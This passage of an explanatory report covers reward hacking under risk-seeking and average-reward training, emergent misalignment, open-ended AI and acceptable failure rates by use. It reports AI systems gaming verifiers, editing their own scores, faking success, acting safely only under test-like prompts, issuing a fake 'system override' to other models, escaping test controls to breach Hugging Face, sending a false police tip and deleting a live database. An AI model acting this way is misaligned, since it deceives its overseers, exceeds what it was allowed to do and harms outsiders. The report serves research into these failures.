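An unreliable verifier can also push a search towards exploits by scoring legitimate answers too low. In a logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve had to find a $110 prize by questioning three guards, some of whom might lie. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models misunderstood the convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve then tried many rewordings and finally earned the full $110 by announcing a fake "system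 override" that ordered the guards to tell the truth.

### When a language model marks the answers

Mathematical verifiers can at least use exact arithmetic. For a medical question, developers may instead write a rubric, a list of points a good answer should cover, and have a language model check each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the verifier's quality matters.

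They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models from different companies then judged the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak verifier agreed with the majority of these judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger verifier agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

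At regular intervals, the team calculated the share of the training verifier's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected.

| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the new credit was therefore undeserved. The model trained with that verifier improved on HealthBench, a separate medical test, until step 200, but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end of training. Exploitation of the weak verifier also grew in medical training runs with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

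The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the kinds of mistake were similar. Both credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, and accepted material that was merely on topic.

Rubrics can also leave out things that matter, and even a perfect check of each criterion can't fix this. Even when a model was trained with a stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

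These experiments used GRPO, which is not a risk-seeking objective, but the optimiser's curse still appears because training repeatedly favours attempts that the verifier overrates. When a score adds up many criteria, its error should usually have a thinner tail, since one grading mistake can add only part of the total. But if the score is a program's speed, a faulty clock could make the program appear thousands of times faster than it is.

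### What the score cannot reveal, and what audits add

AlphaEvolve's impossible scores made some exploits easy to spot. With a pass/fail verifier, a wrong answer that passes gets the same 1 as a right answer. Moya and colleagues analyse this case for training on expected reward. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. In their simplified model of training, q grows when

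(h − g) · (g − n) + q · |h − g|² > 0

Here g, h and n are the directions in which moving the parameters makes correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. The first term is positive when learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. The second term can't be negative, and if the directions stay fixed it grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself. In one simulation, hacks started as 10% of accepted answers and correctness improved throughout. When hacks started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when they started at 50%, it fell from the start.

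They also prove that no analysis of the training record can reliably detect hacks. Suppose the verifier accepts answers X and Y, but only one is right. Every score and parameter update would be the same whichever one was right, so the record can't show which answer to discourage, even if it includes more scores from the same verifier.

Useful warning signs may still exist. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap was smallest at about the point where the judges' scores peaked, while the training score kept rising. The measure uses no outside judges and worked in four training runs, but it may not work elsewhere.

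Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which show whether an accepted answer is really correct. Their correction makes the audited hacks less likely, but leaves out any part of the change that would affect how fast the overall acceptance rate rises. They tested it on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that got those two right but earlier ones wrong.

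After ordinary training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with audits of every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. These effects are large, but the researchers had planted the flaw and first trained the model on data in which 30% of the examples exploited it. Their audits were also always right, which may be hard to achieve for medical answers or open research problems.

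The pattern of scoring errors matters as well as their number, because a model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters learned to solve school maths problems. Reversing 10% of the rewards at random did no measurable harm. Rewarding only the format of the answer led to 97% correct formatting but only 23% to 26% accuracy, compared with 44% under exact grading.

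*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer for each of 64 prompts, and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Training suppressed wrong answers that few prompts shared and amplified those that many shared. If this result extends to discovery, training on a single open problem could be especially vulnerable, because the same verifier scores every attempt and no other problem trains the model away from exploiting the flaw.

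Audits designed for average reward may also fail under a risk-seeking objective. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes a scheme that checks accepted answers at random and penalises each detected hack enough to offset the undetected ones. Suppose a hack scores 1 but deserves 0, and the audits check one accepted answer in four. A detected hack then scores −3, so hacks average zero, and honest work that scores 0.5 is the better choice on average.

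Under the entropic objective with a β of 10, however, the same hack is worth about 0.97, because the three in four that escape the audit determine almost all of its value. Auditors would have to check more than 99% of accepted answers to make honest work, at 0.5, the better choice. Designers who use a risk-seeking objective would do better to check every attempt that receives a large weight, which is practical if there are only a few.

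### Loopholes in simulated laws

Like verifiers, laws set measurable conditions that people can meet without doing what the lawmakers wanted. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated sets of rules to test whether training would lead models to find such loopholes. They based 32 on real regulations with known loopholes, removing the amendments that authorities had later made to close them. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those planted loopholes into fictional worlds.

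The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, received the rules and the simulation's scoring method, then wrote a plan in ordinary language. A second model translated the plan into actions and calculated the result. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it and training continued. Plans that broke the new rules scored zero. The rest earned rewards based on their rank in the batch, with a bonus for any that beat the best result so far.

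Without being told to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61% of the known ones in the historical rules, and 91% of the strategies it found matched a real amendment. Sampling the same number of plans from the untrained model found 54% of the known loopholes, and an evolutionary search found 53%. Training helped, but a large search without it found most of the same loopholes.

The model may have read about some of the historical loopholes before the experiment, and the growing list of new rules showed it the kind of strategy that had worked. The planted loopholes are a better test of discovery. In the fictional worlds, 33% of the model's distinct strategies matched none of the planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues count these strategies as novel, but some may not work.

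Safety training did little to prevent this, because models tend to refuse openly harmful requests, and a request to get the best result under a set of rules looks harmless. Closing a loophole often left the underlying weakness in place, and the search then found subtler loopholes.

### Cheap to repair, if someone notices

Many exploits do no damage because they happen inside a test. The misplaced polygon points harmed nobody, and a better formula fixed the verifier. Researchers training agents in the environments of *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, saw one put increasingly complex code into its actions until the language model judging them wrongly accepted the result. Adding one check on the style of the actions stopped this.

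Designers can also learn from an exploit where their scoring differs from what they want. Liu and colleagues suggest using loophole searches to audit real regulations. Such audits could find weaknesses in a simulation before a company uses them. Some of their model's strategies matched reforms that people had proposed but not yet enacted.

Surprising results can also expose people's mistakes. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew which values satisfied an inequality about polynomials, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by ruling out all the others, but it ruled out fewer than they expected. When they examined its polynomials, they found a condition in the problem that they had overlooked, which led them to propose new inequalities. They would have missed this if they had treated every unexpected result as an error.

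The argument is strongest when the system produces one result that experts can check, as in mathematics, and weaker when the flaw in the scoring is subtle. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every attempt in the background. In one case, a model asked to name the features that determined a decision learned to list eight when only three mattered. The training score did not reflect this error, so without the exact verifier the researchers would have had little reason to fix anything.

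Repairs are also harder when training changes a model that people will keep using. Fixing the verifier does not remove what the model has already learned, and some exploits may affect its behaviour on other tasks.

### No direct comparison yet

A short search of the literature found no experiment that compares rates of reward hacking under risk-seeking and average-reward objectives. The claim that risk-seeking objectives lead to more hacking is therefore based on the mathematics of selection and on examples from systems that favour top scores. AlphaEvolve's exploits show that such a system can find flaws in its scoring, but they don't show that average-reward training would have found fewer.

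Average-reward training is not safe either. It produced the 2.2% accuracy in the digit task and the undeserved credit in the rubric study. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a small worked example in which the exploits had the largest apparent advantages, and a standard average-reward method settled on them while the true reward collapsed.

A fair comparison would train the same model against the same flawed verifier with the same number of attempts, and change only the objective's weights. An exact verifier could score every attempt in the background, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. The rewards would need at least three levels so that the two objectives can rank policies differently. The experiment should also include flaws that give higher rewards than honest work and flaws that give lower ones, since the theory predicts that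 a risk-seeking objective will amplify the first kind and may suppress the second.

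## Does risky behaviour learned in training carry over to use?

An exploit learned in training matters most if people go on using the model that found it. The model may repeat the exploit on similar tasks, or learning to exploit flaws may make it behave worse on unrelated tasks. Some designers also want systems that never stop exploring, which would bring the risks of exploration into everyday use.

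### When the same exploit turns up again

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether exploits spread from one task to another. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research built four training environments, each with a deliberate flaw, and trained language models in them without telling the models to cheat. The table is based on IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*.

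| Task | Flaw | What models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful and harmless requests | Test-like requests had a different writing style from everyday ones | To behave safely only when a request looked like a test |
| Answering questions and grading the answers | Audits of the grades were rare | To report success whether or not the answer was right |
| Summarising text | The reward counted matching words and phrases, not meaning | To copy text |
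| Writing code | Models could edit the field that held their score | To change the score |

Models found the first two exploits by chance, earned a reward and then repeated them more often, whereas copying text earned a reward from the start. A risk-seeking objective could therefore make models learn more quickly to claim success falsely, if such claims are rare at first and score well. It would probably affect copying less.

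In some cases, the models' ordinary performance scores held steady or improved while the cheating spread, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the training run was successful.

The team also tested whether a model trained in one environment would cheat in another, or learn a new exploit there more quickly. IBM Research describes the exploits as general skills that carry over to new tasks. The study's abstract uses more cautious wording, describing the transfer as "structured but limited". This suggests that the learned cheating recurs under some conditions, and is weaker evidence of a general tendency to cheat.

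Exploits also passed between models. When the team trained a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" that had learned to cheat, the student cheated more too. Discarding the model that explored may therefore not eliminate the exploits if its outputs help to train a successor. In several cases, however, exploits were less persistent when models had learned them by imitation than when they had learned them through reinforcement learning.

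Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar case in commercial training. A version of its Claude model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic thinks the model picked up the habit in environments whose prompts included a reviewer. The company went back to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.

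### From cheating on tasks to wider misconduct

More seriously, a model that learns to cheat may behave worse in general. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to behave badly in those other ways.

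Outsiders can't inspect Claude or the environments Anthropic used, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They set programming problems whose tests a model could pass without solving the problem, for instance by ending the program early with a signal that means success. They trained the models with a variant of GRPO, so the results concern ordinary training and not a risk-seeking objective.

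The models learned about the hacks in one of two ways. In some runs, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In others, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that discussed the hacks, and the prompt didn't mention them. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. After training on the documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

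The researchers then gave the models six tests for misconduct. The table shows how often some of the cheating models misbehaved, overall and on the two tests where most of the misconduct occurred.

| Model | Source of the hacks | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
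| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The misconduct was less general than the averages suggest. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, framing a colleague accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. The prompted runs in the table are also among the worst of all the prompted runs. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, hardly changed in the prompted setting, and its misconduct fell when the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts.

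Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. Compared with these models, Olmo 32B clearly behaved worse after learning to cheat from the documents. The result for Olmo 7B is less certain, because the version that could not cheat had also drifted towards misconduct. The documents may be part of the cause, since they made two of the four models behave worse before any reinforcement learning began. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this effect.

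The percentages are low partly because the marking was strict. Golechha and colleagues counted only answers with a clearly bad intention, because they had found that the original tests counted gibberish and confusion from smaller models as misconduct. Even so, only the cheating, not broader misconduct, was consistent across their runs. Learning to cheat can make a model worse in other ways, but does not reliably do so.

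Anthropic reported stronger effects in August 2026. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real training environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. It then tested the model in simulations where another language model made up the results of the trained model's actions. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated computer systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons.

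The same model misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations before this training, so the training was very probably the cause. But flawed environments made up a far larger share of the training in this experiment than they would in a normal run. When Anthropic reviewed its normal mix in the spring of 2026, it found problems in just over 10% of environments, and some of those were merely broken. The experiment does not show how many flawed environments a model can train on before its behaviour elsewhere gets worse.

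Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much as the experimental model either. The company attributes much of this to finding and fixing flawed training environments. That is plausible, but the public models also differ in other ways, including training meant to improve their behaviour.

### The same action for different reasons

In the 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues used "inoculation prompts" to tell the model during training that cheating was permitted. The model still cheated during training, but this worsened its behaviour elsewhere less than cheating without the prompts did.

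A possible explanation is that the instruction changes what the model learns about itself. Rewarding a hack that the prompt forbids also strengthens any traits in the model associated with breaking rules, whereas a model that uses the same hack with the prompt's permission is following instructions.

Golechha and colleagues could not clearly reproduce the benefit. They trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, some forbidding the hacks and others permitting or requesting them. The model learned to cheat with all six, and learned soonest when the prompt asked it to. Models trained with the permissive prompts misbehaved most on the colleague and monitor tests, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would predict. The experiment is weak evidence against the method because it used a single small model and a KL penalty that the researchers later suspected of reducing emergent misalignment.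 It is still a good reason to test the method on the model in question before relying on it.

Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, build a more general proposal on these findings. They distinguish between exploring actions (what a model does) and exploring motives (why it does it and how it regards itself while doing it). By motives they mean features inside the model, not feelings. These features influence its choices across many situations and describe the character it is acting out more than the task at hand.

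A reward usually depends only on the action. A model that is helpful out of goodwill and one that is helpful to avoid being corrected can therefore give identical answers throughout training and earn identical rewards. Training then does not favour either model, although they may behave very differently in a new situation.

Riché and colleagues see this as an opportunity as well as a danger. If training rewards actions regardless of motive, designers may be able to choose the model's motives without making it worse at its task. Forbidding a high-reward action creates an incentive to get around the ban. Encouraging the model to take the same action for a better reason doesn't reduce its reward, so training should be less likely to undo this.

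Inoculation prompts are one way to limit this carry-over. Designers could also let a model report that a task is open to cheating, discard attempts in which its reasoning shows a bad motive, or adjust its internal activity when that activity shifts towards an unwanted character. A less direct method is to train the model beforehand on documents in which competitive behaviour is not linked with malice. Learning to compete hard for a reward might then be less likely to make the model malicious.

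This proposal would matter more under risk-seeking objectives, because they give most of the weight to a few attempts. Any motive that happened to accompany those attempts would be reinforced unusually strongly. If the highest-scoring attempts came from cheating in defiance of instructions, the effect on character could be larger than under training for average reward. This is an inference from how the objectives work, and none of these studies tests it.

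The proposal has weaknesses that Riché and colleagues acknowledge. A model might learn to describe its motives well while something else drives its behaviour. Discarding attempts with bad motives may not work, because models can pick up a trait even from data filtered to remove it. No experiment has cleanly separated the effect of motives from the effect of actions. Inoculation prompts change both the instructions and the model's view of itself, so it is unclear which change matters when they succeed.

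### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a main cause, since the models were looking for solutions to their test questions.

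OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which the company says "may have contributed" to what the model did in the tests. If so, an exploit carried over to similar tasks, which is consistent with the experiments. But OpenAI based this view on past records, and did not train a second model without the cheating to see whether it would behave better.

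Persistence was another cause. Of the 898 test questions, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the questions the models discussed with one another during the incident. Many of the models already had the answer they needed but continued with unnecessary intrusions because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer.

Ordinary training can produce both this kind of persistence and habitual guessing if giving up scores no better than failing. OpenAI does not attribute the incident to a risk-seeking objective.

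What a model learns in training can make misconduct more likely without making it inevitable, and the setting also matters. The tests ran without many of the protections that OpenAI applies to its public products. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them. During the incident itself, some of the models recognised that the intrusion was wrong and refused to take part.

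Anthropic reported milder cases in October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, which the police system marked as spam.

Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, because the model worked around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given. The company judged the real-world effects to be minimal, but the police objected that it had taken two months to detect and report the false tip. Search Engine Journal does not mention a risk-seeking objective as a cause.

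### Systems that never stop exploring

A model trained with a risk-seeking objective will usually settle on its best answers after enough training. Some researchers want systems that never settle, which they call open-ended. They compare these systems with biological evolution or science, which keep producing new things without working towards a fixed goal.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a precise definition. A person watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs or strategies, and tries to predict what will come later. Let L(t, T) be the average error in predicting what appears at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later time T′ with

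L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

Someone who stopped watching at time t would therefore always have harder surprises ahead. The system is learnable if seeing more always helps, so that for any t < t′ < T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

An open-ended system is learnable and stays novel. The television static that can trap curious agents is learnable but soon stops being novel. A television that switches to an unrelated kind of static at random intervals stays novel but isn't learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help to predict the next one.

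By this definition, the Go-playing program AlphaGo was open-ended during training. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people could improve by studying them. But it could do this only in Go. Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence would need the same ability across many fields, since it would have to discover things not in its training data.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone could control an open-ended AI system. Their main concern was that its designers influence the results only indirectly. In ordinary training, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy, but in an open-ended search the designer sets up conditions that might lead to something good, and the agents that emerge may develop their own aims.

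Evolution shows how an agent's goals can differ from the objective that shaped it. It selected for survival and reproduction, but it produced humans, who want food, love and knowledge and often use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value comes from this departure from evolution's "goal". An agent's departure from its designer's incentives is normally a safety failure, but in an open-ended search it might also produce the most valuable results.

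Past attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and damaged the ecosystem. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how well people can control open-ended systems, and they make few firm recommendations.

One research problem they propose, which also applies to risk-seeking search, is whether a system can find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. A search for new ways to control a robot normally identifies destructive methods by running them. They suggest a simple test in which a program must discover as many new behaviours as possible without once crashing into a wall.

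Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and hope that safe exploration methods will help. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, since the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. They also argue that safety and usefulness overlap. If a system's products become too complex for people to understand, people can no longer supervise the system, and it is no longer open-ended for them by the definition above.

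That overlap is only partial. Learnability requires people's predictions to improve as they see more, but the predictions could still be poor. People might also understand a new weapon well and still be unable to stop its use.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before large-scale deployment. A safety test covers what a system has produced so far, but an open-ended system will later produce things that the testers could not anticipate. They give a recent example from OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents act on a user's behalf. One agent reportedly added instructions to the file that governed its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

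Unpredictability does not by itself make a system dangerous, and Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone do not imply misalignment.

They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must reduce the third. Their evidence is that OpenClaw gained over 300,000 users in 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its collection of add-ons. This shows that safety work can fall behind growth, but not that it must. Isolating the agents better could make them safer without making them slower or less original.

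The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Sheth and colleagues do not want broad restrictions on open-ended research, and Hughes and colleagues say that nobody should aim to build a system with the safety problems they describe. They differ mainly over which problems can be dealt with after they appear. Hughes and colleagues expect some problems to be impossible to foresee, so they want systems and institutions that can respond as problems arise. That works only if people survive the first failure and can repair the damage. Sheth and colleagues worry most about severe or irreversible failures, and would allow much freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery.

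## Where is a high rate of failure acceptable?

The acceptable failure rate for a use depends on whether the value comes from the best attempt or every attempt, whether a verifier can easily and correctly recognise success, whether failures stay contained, whether people can undo them, and who bears the consequences.

### How much each failure may cost

Policy A always scores 0.6, while policy B scores 1.0 one time in ten and 0.4 otherwise. When only the best of ten attempts counts, B averages about 0.79, which is 0.19 more than A. But ten attempts with B produce nine failures on average, so A is the better choice if each failure does more than about 0.02 of harm (0.19 divided by nine), measured on the same scale as the rewards.

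The break-even cost peaks at about 0.021 with 11 or 12 attempts and drops below 0.009 with 50, because the extra failures add up faster than the best score rises. Stopping at the first success raises the break-even cost more than adding attempts does. With a limit of ten attempts, B then fails about 5.9 times on average, and the break-even cost is about 0.033.

All this assumes a perfect verifier. If the verifier wrongly passes one in ten misses, and the user picks at random from the attempts that pass, the average result of ten attempts falls from 0.79 to 0.68, and the break-even cost falls from 0.021 to less than 0.009.

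A rare disaster can also dominate the average harm per failure. If 999 failures in 1,000 do no harm and the other one does 100 units of harm, the average is 0.1, nearly five times the break-even level. If the disaster is irreversible, there may be no later attempts to make up for it.

Finally, the person who chooses the policy may not bear the losses from its failures. A developer who bears a tenth of the loss would gain from B until the total loss per failure reached about 0.21, ten times the level at which B stops being worthwhile overall.

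The table applies these considerations to eight uses.

| Use | Which attempts count | Verifier | Can people undo a failure? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | The best | A proof checker | There is nothing to undo | The developer |
| Faster programs | The best | Tests and a clock | Yes, before release | The developer |
| Gene-therapy design | The best of those tested | A predictor, then experiments | Usually, inside the laboratory | The laboratory |
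| Hazardous biology | The best, which may be the most dangerous | Experiments that carry risks themselves | Not after a release | The public |
| Fiction and brainstorming | The best | The user | Yes | The user, in reading time |
| Medical advice | Every one | Often nobody | Not always | The patient |
| Driving and industrial control | Every one | Often only the outcome | Often not | Passengers, workers, bystanders |
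| Agents on live systems | Every one | Often nobody beforehand | Sometimes, with backups | Users and outsiders |

### Proofs and programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus tries to prove open conjectures in Lean, a formal language. According to Aarhus University, where one of the system's co-developers works, a compiler verifies every logical step. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, including two that had been open for 56 years. It failed on more than 97% of them, but a failed proof wastes only computing time and misleads nobody, because the compiler rejects it.

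Without the compiler, the same failure rate would create much more work for people. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier DeepMind search for solutions to Erdős problems, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct". Someone had to read and reject the other 187. With Lean, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the question Erdős asked, but only once per problem.

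Published costs can leave out failed attempts. *h1* (2026) compares another theorem-proving system with AlphaProof Nexus on the cost of successful searches only. The relevant cost of a discovery is the total spent divided by the number of successes. AlphaProof Nexus cost a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of its 353 attempts had cost $300, each solution would have cost almost $12,000, which may still be cheap for a question that had been open for half a century.

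On a set of six Erdős problems, *h1* reports a success rate of 69% with one attempt and 80% with three. AlphaProof Nexus achieved 72% with one attempt. Which result is better depends mainly on how much each attempt costs to run, because a failed attempt at these problems has few other consequences.

Searching for faster programs is almost as safe, because a slow or broken program wastes only computing time as long as it stays in the test environment. But tests cover only some inputs, so a program that passes them can still fail after someone installs it.

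### Two kinds of laboratory science

In laboratory science, every real test costs money. *Reinforcement-guided generative protein language models enable de novo design* (Ferraz, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to design new protein shells for AAV, a virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. A laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. In the example, B stops being worthwhile once a test costs more than about 2% of the value of a perfect design.

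Researchers therefore use a cheaper score to decide what to test. *GENERator* (2025) describes a model that writes stretches of DNA meant to control how active a gene is. Researchers choose which designs to test using a second model's predictions of how well each would work. The predicted score is a proxy, like the score for denoising cell data in TTT-Discover. Searching for the highest scores may fill the laboratory's limited test slots with designs whose scores are too high. Those failures are expensive, but their effects are contained and the experiments reveal them.

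A high rate of failure is harder to accept in hazardous biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes how models have progressed from designing single proteins to whole genomes. No published study has yet shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that was then confirmed by experiment, but the review finds that turning a design into a physical organism is becoming easier.

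Using AI to design organisms can produce real discoveries, but nobody can recall an organism that has spread. The greatest danger may come from the highest-scoring design rather than from the failures, which usually harm nobody. Being able to discard failures therefore doesn't make the search safe.

"Science" is too broad a category for deciding how much failure to accept. Gene therapy and pathogen research may use similar models and equipment, but a risk-seeking objective that suits gene therapy could be reckless in pathogen research.

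### When variety helps and when it harms

A writer who asks for ten openings to a story can use one and ignore the rest. Because the writer checks the results, a failure wastes only the time spent reading it, which is short for an opening line but would be much longer for a novel.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that people value variety in a model's output in opposite ways depending on the task. In creative writing, variety is the aim, so repetitive output is a failure. If a model gives varied answers to a factual question, such as what the capital of France is, some of them are wrong. When a model describes people, too little variety can erase minorities or reduce them to stereotypes. When it has to refuse dangerous requests, someone can exploit any variation in its responses.

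*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between brainstorming tools and coding agents. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be consistent but bad for brainstorming. A coding agent in an automated software pipeline needs to be consistent because its users expect the same input to produce the same output.

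A single question can call for both variety and reliability. Dhingra gives the example of a patient who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A good answer offers a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy, and always gives safe doses. The patient needs variety within the answer, but training for best-of-k tolerates large differences between answers, so one patient could get an excellent plan and the next a dangerous one.

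Patients often can't tell good advice from bad, and they bear the harm from following bad advice. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) therefore includes a measure called Worst@k. The model answers each of 60 cases ten times, and the measure averages the lowest score among k of those answers, whereas best-of-k uses the highest. Under Worst@10, policy A scores 0.6 and policy B scores almost exactly 0.4, because B's occasional excellent answers barely affect its score.

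### Machines and live systems

Safety engineers set limits on failure rather than accept more failures in exchange for better results. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. High variance is a problem even when average performance is acceptable, because operators can't predict what the system will do.

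Designers could use a driving policy that fails nine times in ten in a simulator to search for a better control method, which they would then have to test separately. The same policy would be unacceptable on a road, even if its best drives were excellent. For a policy that will control a real vehicle, training with explicit limits on dangerous behaviour is more suitable.

For software agents, the acceptable failure rate depends largely on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant had only suggested the deletion, a programmer could have refused.

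An average success rate hides how predictable the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, finding the success rate p for that task, and averaging

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at every task scores only 0.04, although both complete the same number of tasks. Designers can keep a consistent agent away from the tasks it fails, but they can't do this when any task may go wrong. Among the 15 models tested, consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

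*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also reports the worst run, the average of the worst fifth of runs, and the share of runs that score above a threshold. Policy A always passes a threshold of 0.5 but never passes 0.9, while policy B passes either threshold 10% of the time. If the work requires a score of 0.9, neither policy is fit to do it alone, even though A avoids risk.

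An agent's failures can also harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. The company that deployed the system is sometimes legally liable for the harm. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds on fares for a family funeral. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay damages.

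### Why an agent that tries everything meets a trap

Irreversible failures also limit how much an agent can safely explore. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that acts indefinitely in a world without restarts. In any world a computer program could describe, the agent is guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. This requirement is modest, because an agent stuck in a trap satisfies it by doing as well as it can there.

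They prove that an agent with this guarantee will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. They argue that incapacitation would be a severe loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, since almost anyone free to act could find a way to come to harm.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to almost perfect rewards for ever. Suppose the agent has tried something ten times and then gives it up. Its experience so far also fits an imaginary world in which an eleventh try would bring the highest possible reward for ever after. An agent that must do well in every possible world can't ignore that one, so it has to keep trying everything. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most

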